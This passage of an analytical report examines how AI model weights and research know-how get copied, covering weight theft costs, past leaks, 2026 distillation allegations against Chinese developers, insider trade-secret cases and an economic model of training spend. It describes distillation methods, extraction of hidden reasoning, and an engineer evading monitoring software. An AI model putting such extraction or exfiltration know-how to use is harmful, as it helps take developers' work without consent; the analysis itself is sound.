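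The thief then needs chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 13 of them, and the thief would probably want two servers with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, the 16 chips would cost about $280,000 a year. A company, a government or a rich criminal gang could afford that, but 16 chips can serve only a small number of people at once. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving its paying customers in the first half of 2026, and a thief who wanted to take over that business would need chips on a similar scale.

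The thief would also have to find customers. Theft of trade secrets is a crime in the United States, and the developer could sue anyone who openly sold the model, so banks and large cloud companies would have good reason to avoid it. The stolen model also goes out of date. Once the developer releases something better, the thief has to break in again or continue the training, which takes far more compute than running the model.

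In some ways, though, a thief is better off than a paying customer. The developer can't close the thief's account, and the thief can retrain the model to answer requests that it used to refuse. The thief can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, while a customer usually sees only the text. This makes the stolen model more useful for training another model. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes how to train a smaller model by having a larger one score every token of the smaller model's answers. A competitor could do this with a stolen model and sell only the smaller one, and the developer would find it hard to prove where the smaller model's abilities came from.

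### Criminals, competitors and states

Criminals could use a stolen model for fraud or hacking, or threaten to publish it unless the developer pays. If they published it, business customers would probably keep paying the developer because they want support and don't want to be sued, but the developer might lose individuals and small companies.

A competitor could do the most commercial damage because it already has chips, engineers and customers. It also has the most to lose if it is in a country where the developer can sue it. A competitor elsewhere runs less risk at home, though it might struggle to sell in other countries a product built on the stolen model.

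An intelligence service may be better able than other thieves to get the file, but less interested in selling it. The developer loses no customers while the service uses the file in secret, so the commercial harm starts only when the state gives the file to companies in its own country.

### Leaks of weights so far

Public evidence doesn't show whether anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice a theft, and neither the thief nor the developer has much reason to disclose one. The most similar well-known cases involve models that were smaller, older or less closely guarded.

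- **NovelAI, October 2022.** Intruders broke into the code repositories of this small company, which sold access to an image generator, and its models soon spread across the internet. Hobbyists built new models from them. NovelAI stayed in business and released better models later.
- **LLaMA, March 2023.** Meta had given approved researchers the weights of this family of language models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan.
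- **Mistral, January 2024.** A model from this French developer appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that the model was an old one.

Only the NovelAI case was the kind of theft the commenter had in mind, in which a company loses the weights of a product it is selling. The company's survival is only mildly reassuring, because its image generator was a modified version of a free model, so it had much less to lose than a developer that had paid for a large run. Meta wasn't selling LLaMA. By the 6*ND* rule, training the largest version on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 million at the price used earlier for a billion-dollar run. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July.

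These cases show that sharing weights with outsiders is risky even when nobody breaks in. But they provide very little evidence of what a developer would lose if someone stole a model that cost several hundred million dollars and was still its best product.

### How answers become training data

Distillation starts with a set of prompts that cover the skill the imitator wants. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them. The imitator throws away the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest token by token, as in pretraining.

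Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026), which reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives the example of researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They selected about 5,000 answers and had another OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages.

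That training would have cost about $15 if each example had 2,000 tokens and the model passed through them once. One pass would have taken about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or between seven and eight H100-hours at 35 per cent utilisation. The researchers would have paid more for the answers than for the training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because an expensive query to an American model produces an answer that the team can keep and reuse.

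A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude to score answers against a set of criteria for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. The post also describes imitators using Claude to write tasks for such training. A student trained on these tasks and grades isn't limited to copying the teacher's words, and could in principle become better than the teacher at some of the tasks.

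### What a student learns well

Distillation works best for the specific skills that post-training brings out. A few thousand good examples can teach a student model to make better use of what it already knows, but they can't supply everything the teacher model learned from trillions of tokens. Lu points out that small models with strong training often beat larger general ones in the fields they were trained for, so a student can match its teacher on a test of one skill and be much worse at everything else.

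Developers of closed models usually hide the model's full reasoning and show customers only the answer and sometimes a summary, but this protects the model less than one might expect. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its success rate rose from 7 to 48 per cent on AppWorld, which tests multi-step tasks in simulated apps, and from 3 to 28 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing faults in real software.

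With an open-weight teacher, Kopiczko and colleagues could measure the effects of the teacher's actions and its reasoning separately. Training on the actions alone raised the same student's AppWorld score from 7 to 18 per cent, and adding short summaries of the reasoning raised it to 35, a larger gain than the actions gave. A student eight times larger went from 12 to 25 per cent on the actions alone, so the method isn't useful only for tiny models. But both students started out very poor at these tasks. A company whose own model is half a year behind the leaders would probably gain less, because its model has already learned most of what these students were taught.

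OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar comparison on cybersecurity skills. OpenAI trained two versions of one pretrained student, one on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what an ordinary user sees. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested, and with less computing the other version did better.

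OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning can limit how much of their hacking ability passes to others. That may be true for imitators who can use a lot of computing power for each answer. Other imitators seem able to learn a good deal from the visible output alone, which a developer can't hide from its customers.

Distillation can also make it harder for a team to learn from its own work. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, says it has decided not to distil competitors' models. ITHome's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* reports a talk in which Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training there, explained why. Zhu said that adding several trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training improves a model quickly, but the team can no longer tell whether its own pretraining was any good, so it learns less about how to make the next model. Zhu also expects distillation to become less useful as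 models' reasoning becomes harder for people to read. ByteDance has an obvious interest in defending its choice, but Zhu admitted that the company is clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and called distillation the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months.

### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

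| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Skills it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, answers to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence" using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. If this account is right, a competitor can start imitating a new model within a day of its release.

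Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, and in July it specifically denied using distillation for Kimi K3. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it hadn't deliberately included other models' output in the pretraining data for its earlier V3 model, though some of the web pages it collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In July talks with the US Commerce Department, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

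The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the companies gained. If each exchange gave MiniMax 2,000 useful tokens, its 13 million exchanges yielded 26 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the several trillion that Zhu mentioned. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded only 300 million tokens, which seems far too few to explain its progress. But the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples were worth training on, and grades can be useful even though each is only a few tokens long. MiniMax's exchanges could therefore well have made a real difference to its coding model.

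Distillation was certainly cheap. If each exchange cost ten cents, which is a guess, MiniMax's campaign would have cost $1.3 million, compared with the about $141 million the company spent on research compute in a year. At that price, distillation is worth doing even if it helps only a little, so companies' use of it doesn't show that they depend on it.

American officials make a much stronger claim. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic accused. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to Infobae, an American official also told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American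 ones.

This calls for caution, because the agencies' count of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" measures use rather than benefit, and because both Anthropic and the US government have an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic argues in its February post that Chinese progress doesn't show that export controls on chips have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Reuters' review, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, was more restrained. It found that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips, but can preserve selected skills in smaller models that cost less to run.

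OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, gives narrower evidence. It describes attempts in July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models and calls them "consistent with adversarial distillation". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the main wave consisted of 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users and that the attempts were "not necessarily successful". OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the users belonged to one group.

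In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. IBTimes UK calls the claim unverified, because it rests mostly on anonymous sources and nobody has published the server logs or training data. Models can also sound alike without one having been trained on the other's output, since developers train them on much of the same text.

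### The revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) calculates this as $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion of a total of $33.242 billion. The estimate is not a measure of distillation, though it is easy to mistake for one.

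The estimate covers every kind of violation. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* lists unauthorised resale as well as use in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as Russia. Mint says the customers probably include AI developers training on Claude's answers. That is a reasonable guess, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't identify the customers.

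The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February would account for very little of this money. Even at a dollar per exchange, which is probably many times the real average, 16 million exchanges would have brought in $16 million, about 1 per cent of the lower estimate of $1.66 billion. Some of those exchanges must have taken place before 2026. Anthropic has since reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers, so the true number of exchanges is higher, but at ten cents each it would take more than 16 billion to reach the lower estimate. Most of the money probably came from people who just wanted to use Claude.

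### How long a lead lasts

Copying, whether by theft or imitation, matters to a developer mainly because it shortens how long the developer has the best model. Comparisons between closed and open-weight models give a rough idea of that time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight language models were about a year behind the best closed ones, with lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the test. In late 2025, it estimated an average lag of around three months, using an index that combines many tests.

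A more recent comparison is between countries. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models' weights, so this gap roughly indicates how far open-weight models trail the best models, though some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models come from elsewhere. A developer that releases the best model in the world can apparently expect a comparable model to be available for free, or nearly free, within a year and perhaps much sooner.

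Much of this lag reflects the followers' own work rather than the time copying takes. DeepSeek, for example, found ways to get more out of fewer chips. Developers everywhere read the same published research, and better methods make any given level of ability cheaper to reach each year. A follower that never looked at a competitor's outputs would still eventually match last year's best model.

A rough calculation shows how much there might be left for copying to explain. 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's figures have training compute growing about fivefold a year and algorithms improving about threefold, so the effective compute behind the best models grows about 15-fold a year. A developer with a sixteenth of the compute and equally good methods would then be about a year behind:

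lag ≈ ln 16 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.02 years

The reported lag is only a little over half of that. Distillation could account for the difference, but so could other things. China's developers may put a larger share of their chips into their best models, or rent chips in other countries. The calculation also assumes equally good methods, which requires know-how to spread freely. If it doesn't, the difference to be explained is even larger. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in ordinary use, in which case the true lag is longer than the reported one. The calculation is too crude to measure distillation's effect, but it is consistent with a large one.

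The leading companies have so far made money despite their short lead. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Part of this gap exists because developers who give away their weights earn little from them, and free models may still force the leaders to charge less. But many customers evidently pay a good deal for a model that is half a year ahead.

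### Before and after the first sale

For a company deciding how much to spend on a run, the timing of the two kinds of copying matters as much as the quality of the copy. A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, including the copies that engineers save during a long run. A copy from the last week is nearly as good as the finished model. A thief could therefore steal the model before it has earned the developer anything, and keeping it off the market would not prevent this.

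Distillation can't begin until outsiders can use the model. The imitator then needs time to collect answers, train a student model and test it. The developer can sell the original throughout, and the imitator pays it for the answers. The developer can also limit who has access, or keep a model for its own research and sell only a smaller one. Distillation mostly reduces what the model earns after its first months, while weight theft puts the whole return on the run at risk.

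A company that feared theft would therefore have reason to delay the run until it could protect the file. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over "security concerns". In 2026 that phrase could equally refer to the risk that a model breaks into other people's computers during training, so the delay is not clear evidence that fear of theft held back a run. Fear of distillation alone would give the company little reason to delay training, because outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot use.

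## Whether research know-how is harder to steal than a model

A company worried that its model weights will be stolen could make its training runs smaller and spend the money on research instead. The 2022 commenter thought research know-how was harder to steal because no single file contains it. Some know-how is very hard to steal because only people who have practised it can use it, but some is a single fact that an engineer can pass on in conversation.

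### Knowledge that papers leave out

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reports that no laboratory managed it from published papers alone. All the successful ones had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, and even that wasn't always enough. In later work, Collins described one obstacle. An electrical lead had to be short, but the papers didn't mention this, partly because people whose lasers worked hadn't always realised that it mattered.

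Knowledge like this, which people gain from practice and haven't written down, is called tacit knowledge. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that even nuclear weapons depend on it. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union didn't test its copy until August 1949. Tacit knowledge explains only part of that delay, because Soviet engineers also had to build reactors and make the plutonium. Similarly, a company that learned a competitor's methods would still be delayed if it had too few chips.

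Large training runs also depend on engineers' experience. When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers have to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy of the model, or look for a broken chip. Meta published the logbook of its OPT run, so anyone can read what its engineers did each time. The logbook is less useful for training a different model on different chips, where the same jump may have another cause.

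Some know-how is also tied to one company's equipment. The Wire China reports that when Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, was looking for work in China, a recruiter passed on feedback from an interview that Google employees might not adapt well to other companies because Google had built most of its own infrastructure. This is much less of a problem for someone who steals a model, because a skilled team can write the software needed to run it without knowing how the developer trained it.

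### Findings that fit in a sentence

Hoffmann and colleagues' main finding was that developers should increase a model's size and its training data together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Anyone who can plan a training run can use that advice immediately. It would have saved Google about $8 million on PaLM, and it would save over $400 million on a billion-dollar run with the same imbalance between model size and data.

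Just knowing that an approach works can be valuable. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning but said that reinforcement learning had produced that reasoning and that more of this training kept improving the results. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so R1 can't be credited entirely to the announcement. But a team that knows an approach has worked can use its chips on that approach instead of testing several others.

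Knowing what failed is useful too. In the earlier example of a $140 million testing programme, the list of the eight ideas that reached the last round would fit on a sheet of paper. Somebody who remembers that list could save a competitor $60 million, and if they also remember which of the eight worked, they could save it most of the remaining $80 million.

Findings like these can stay useful longer than a model. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a team with year-old methods needs three times as much compute as the leader to get the same result. It would have to spend $1.5 billion to match a $500 million run, so a full year's findings could save it up to $1 billion on that run. They would also save it money on later runs, until the point when it would have made the same discoveries itself or read about them. No single engineer knows everything a company learned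 in a year, but even a tenth of that value would be $100 million.

### What intruders and insiders have taken

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the hacker read discussions on an employee forum but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, and nobody has shown that a competitor received or used the information.

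The public record is much fuller on Ding, who worked on systems that join thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took trade secrets about Google's chips, its network cards and the software that makes them work together, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The Wire China reports that he pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into a notes app, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal account. Pasting removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looks for.

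Ding took more than 14,000 pages this way, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets. Even with screenshots, the PDFs probably came to a few gigabytes, hundreds of times less than a trillion-parameter model. Google's software was checking about six million uploads and downloads a day. In December 2023, about 19 months after the first thefts, its security team asked Ding about 66 uploaded files and closed the case when he signed a statement that he had deleted anything confidential. Google discovered the rest later that month, after an outsider reported that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing.

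At the trial, the two sides disagreed about what the files were worth. Prosecutors said the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers replied that over 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of Google's system from the documents. Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them again after uploading them.

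A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In September, the judge sentenced Ding to about a year in prison and ordered him to pay over $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

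The only benefit to Ding's company that anyone has shown is a small investment. The Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus took a 7 per cent stake, for which it usually pays $300,000. Ding had impressed investors with his experience at Google, so he might have got the money without the files. His lawyers say the company is defunct. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US State Department imposed sanctions on the company and on MiraclePlus in October 2026. The department said the company had "engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, which leaves open whether it gained anything.

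Ding's case shows how easily an employee can take written know-how. But he founded the company in October 2023 and lost his access to Google's network that December, so he hardly had time to build anything. The case therefore doesn't prove that documents are useless without the team that wrote them, and it provides little evidence about what a large, well-funded company could have done with them.

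### xAI's lawsuits and the problem of proof

Know-how that is spread across a whole company can still be stored in one place. Source code, for example, is the written part of a developer's engineering. In the summer of 2025, eight employees left xAI for OpenAI or accepted offers there, and xAI accused two of them of taking files. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* reports that xAI alleged Xuechen Li had uploaded the company's entire source code to a personal cloud account and Jimmy Fraiture had copied source code and other internal material to a personal device. If the allegation against Li is true, one person took all of xAI's source code.

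xAI sued Li, and in September 2025 it sued OpenAI too. Li has denied wrongdoing, and the case against him was still active in June 2026. He never started at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer after a court temporarily barred him from working there. That made the other lawsuit harder to win, because OpenAI could hardly have used Li's files if he had never joined.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026, then dismissed it permanently on 15 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) quotes her as writing that asking candidates about their previous work is routine.

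xAI didn't show that OpenAI had benefited, but the court didn't rule it out, because the case ended before xAI could demand OpenAI's internal records. Beck Reed Riden, a law firm, argues that without such records it may be impossible to prove that stolen code shaped a particular model. Calls to customers are evidence that a company stole a customer list, but an improved model is weaker evidence that it stole a training method, because models improve all the time for other reasons.

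Unusually fast progress can sometimes reveal that a company is using stolen code. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a developer of self-driving cars, accused former executives of taking its code to a new company, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed this independently in that time, and the judge found this convincing enough to grant a preliminary injunction. That isn't a final verdict, but the case is the best evidence here that a recipient gained anything. It also fits Collins' findings, since the code arrived with people who knew how it worked.

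### Hiring and publication

Much know-how leaves with staff who take no files. In 2022, the chairman of a Chinese start-up that had hired Ding asked him whether he could tell colleagues about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge wasn't, once a person had left the job. He was partly wrong, because the law protects a trade secret even when someone carries it in memory. But former employers have trouble enforcing that protection. California courts won't assume that people will use their old employer's secrets just because they do similar work for a competitor, so the employer has to show that somebody improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

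In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new "superintelligence" group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. One such bonus would equal about 2 per cent of OpenAI's research compute budget for 2024, so a recruit who helped Meta avoid a few expensive mistakes could have been worth the money. But Meta was also paying for talent, and outsiders can't tell how much the recruits remembered and how much they worked out after they arrived. There is no public evidence that Meta gained secrets this way.

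When the only engineer who understands part of the training system leaves, the developer may lose that knowledge altogether, whereas it still has its model weights after someone copies them. The Next Web reports that all 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left by June 2026.

The commenter points out that research is naturally more distributed, which makes the know-how as a whole harder to steal but parts of it easier to lose. Suppose 20 people know a finding, and each has a one in ten chance of moving to a competitor in a given year. If they decide independently, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them moves (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the know-how is instead a skill that takes all 20 people working together, the competitor will almost certainly not get it.

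Companies also give know-how away. In the spring of 2022, Google and DeepMind published detailed papers on PaLM and Chinchilla but kept both models' weights to themselves. This counts against the commenter's explanation, since a company that preferred research to large runs because it could keep the results secret wouldn't have published them. They may have published to attract researchers, who like to have their names on papers, or because the findings seemed to have little commercial value at the time. But in March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, training compute and methods out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition as one of the reasons.

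### Stolen weights and stolen know-how compared

The table separates know-how in documents and code from know-how in people's heads, because they leave a company in such different ways.

| | Weights | Documents and code | Know-how in people's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of taking | One very large file; takes a break-in or a dishonest insider | Many small files that many employees can open | A competitor can hire the person or ask a friend |
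| Ease of use | Quick, with suitable chips | Slow without people who understand the system | Quick for a single finding, slow for a skill that needs a team |
| How long the value lasts | Until a better model is available, often less than a year | Code ages with the system; designs can last longer | A finding lasts until others discover it; practical skill can last for many models |
| Whether the owner notices | Perhaps, because the transfer is so large | Often late or never | The departure is obvious, but not what the person passes on |
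| Legal protection | Fairly clear against someone who openly sells the model | Clear against the person who took them, weak against a new employer unless it took part or used them | Weak, because the owner has to show that someone disclosed or used a particular secret |

A thief who wants a working model soon and has no experienced team is better off stealing the weights. A strong competitor may prefer know-how, because it already has a model and wants to make the next one better. In either case, the developer has little legal recourse if the thief is in a country that won't enforce a foreign judgment.

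The difference between weights and know-how may also be shrinking. AI Frontiers points out that a stolen model that can do AI research would give the thief a tireless researcher. Anthropic's staff already use Claude to run experiments. If models take over more of this work, some of the skill that only engineers used to have will be in the weights, where a thief could copy it. The models' working notes may also record decisions that engineers never wrote down.

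### Whether moving money into research helps

Suppose two companies want to build equally good models. The first does a $1 billion run with existing methods. The second spends $500 million on research, finds a way to get twice as much from each unit of compute, and then does a $500 million run. A thief who steals the weights of either model gets the same capabilities and can take the same customers. The thief benefits from the second company's research even without stealing the research itself, because it made the model better.

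The second company recovers more easily. If its next model needs ten times as much effective compute, it can train that model for $5 billion, while the first company must pay $10 billion. But the second company also has a secret that the first doesn't, its new method. A competitor who hears about the method can match the current model with a $500 million run instead of a $1 billion one, without stealing any weights.

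Moving money from a large run to research therefore changes the kind of risk a company faces more than it reduces the risk. The company has less to fear from a thief who takes only the weights, and more from staff who leave or talk too freely. The commenter was right that hackers would find it harder to steal everything a research team knows than to steal one model, but this is a weak reason to prefer research, because a competitor often needs only a few of the findings and can get them legally.

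A company can also move only so much money from large training runs to research. Better methods multiply what a run's compute can achieve, so they earn nothing until the company trains a model with them. Half of OpenAI's research budget for 2024 could have paid for five times as many final runs, or for one much larger run, but experiments alone would not have produced a product. Engineers also learn from large runs which methods still work at full size and what to do when thousands of chips start failing. If a company avoided large runs for fear of theft, its engineers would get less of the practice that makes their know-how so hard to steal.

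## How far the risk of copying should reduce spending

Companies can respond to the risk of copying by spending less on both training runs and research, but they can't avoid it by moving money from training runs into research. How much less they should spend depends on how soon a copy appears and how much of its earnings the developer keeps afterwards. Economists have studied copying in other industries since about 1960. In most of those industries, it reduces an innovator's earnings but rarely makes the innovation unprofitable.

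### Imitation in other industries

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that companies would do too little basic science because much of its value goes to people who didn't pay for it. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) extended the argument to invention in general. He expected companies to invest too little because invention is risky, inventors keep only part of the value they create, and information costs the same to produce however many people use it. He was comparing real companies with an ideal economy, so companies could spend a lot and still invest too little by his standard.

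Arrow also noticed that information is hard to sell, because any buyer can reproduce it and become a competitor. AI developers avoid this problem by selling a model's answers and keeping its weights. But Arrow thought that no law could fully protect ownership of information, since using it productively always reveals some of it. Distillation is an example, because it trains a new model on the answers of an existing one.

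Edwin Mansfield's research group was the first to measure how much imitators save. Its 1981 study, which Mansfield summarises in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating companies estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14. On average, legal imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that its competitors lacked.

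Competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. The innovators had launched them anyway, mostly because they expected to profit even if imitators soon appeared.

An AI model is probably much cheaper to imitate than the products Mansfield studied. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2024, a rival who knew all of OpenAI's research results could have repeated its final runs with about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. Somebody who steals the weights needs no training run at all. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mansfield's costs include factories and marketing, and a thief would have to pay for the equivalents, chips and a sales operation.

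Two large surveys asked American research managers what protects their profits from imitation. The earlier one, the Yale survey, covered 650 managers in 130 lines of business, who rated each kind of protection on a seven-point scale (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues 2013, *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, a reprint of a 1987 paper). For new products, managers in four fifths of the industries rated sales and service efforts above 5, while only a fifth of the industries rated patents that highly. Lead time, the innovator's head start, also generally scored well above patents. Drugs were the clearest exception.

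*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) describes a similar survey from Carnegie Mellon University, which 1,478 research laboratories answered in 1994. Managers estimated that secrecy and lead time had each protected just over half of their new products, and patents the smallest share. Secrecy had been the weakest of the main methods for products in the Yale survey, and Cohen and colleagues don't know why it became so much more important. They also warn that counting innovations can mislead, because a method that protects only a tenth of them may protect the most valuable ones.

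AI developers also rely heavily on secrecy and lead time, but weight theft can remove both at once. A manufacturer that learns a competitor's secret process may still need months to build a plant, whereas a team with stolen weights and enough chips could run the model much sooner.

After that, the developer's earnings depend on what else it has. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* uses the term "regime of appropriability" for the conditions, apart from the structure of companies and markets, that determine how much profit an innovator can capture. The most important are the nature of the technology and how well the law protects it. The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that when imitation is easy, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to make money from an innovation, such as factories or a sales network.

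For an AI developer, those assets include chips, contracts, and the software that customers have built around its model. Other companies own some of these assets. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that about 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models. If an equally good but cheaper model became available, those companies could offer it to the same customers the next day.

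### A model of the decision

The model below is an illustration made for this report, and its inputs are guesses. Suppose a training run costs *C* and the resulting AI model earns *A* × *C*^*b* a year, after the cost of serving customers, for *T* years, until something better replaces it. *A* reflects the size of the market, and *b* reflects how much a larger run adds to earnings. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the cost of the run raises earnings by 41 per cent.

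Copying arrives at random, at a yearly rate *h*. The chance that nobody has copied the model by time *t* is e^(−ht), so a rate of 0.2 means an 18 per cent chance of a copy within a year, and a rate of 1 means 63 per cent. Once there is a copy, the developer keeps a share *s* of its earnings. Before anyone knows when the copy will come, the expected share at time *t* is

s + (1 − s) × e^(−ht)

Later earnings are worth less than immediate ones, so the model discounts them at a rate *r*, here 10 per cent a year. Adding up the discounted shares over the *T* years gives a multiplier:

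M = s(1 − e^(−rT))/r + (1 − s)(1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/(r + h)

The expected value of the run is A × C^b × M − C. The company should enlarge the run until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens at

C = (bAM)^(1/(1−b))

Copying affects only *M*. When *b* is 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the best spending changes with the square of *M*.

In a mild case, the AI model lasts one year, the rate of copying is 0.2 per year, and the developer keeps half its earnings after a copy appears. Copying lowers *M* from 0.952 to 0.908, and the best spending falls by 9 per cent. In a severe case, the AI model lasts two years, the rate of copying is 1 per year, and the developer keeps only a fifth of its earnings after a copy appears. *M* falls from 1.813 to 1.009, and the best spending falls by 69 per cent.

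| | Life *T* (years) | Copying rate *h* | Share kept *s* | Fall in best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild case | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Mild, but the developer keeps less | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Mild, but the AI model lasts longer | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Mild, but copying is faster | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Severe case | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 69% |

Faster copying accounts for more of the gap than either of the other two changes alone, but the three reinforce each other. A quick copy does little damage if most customers stay with the original or if a better AI model will soon replace it.

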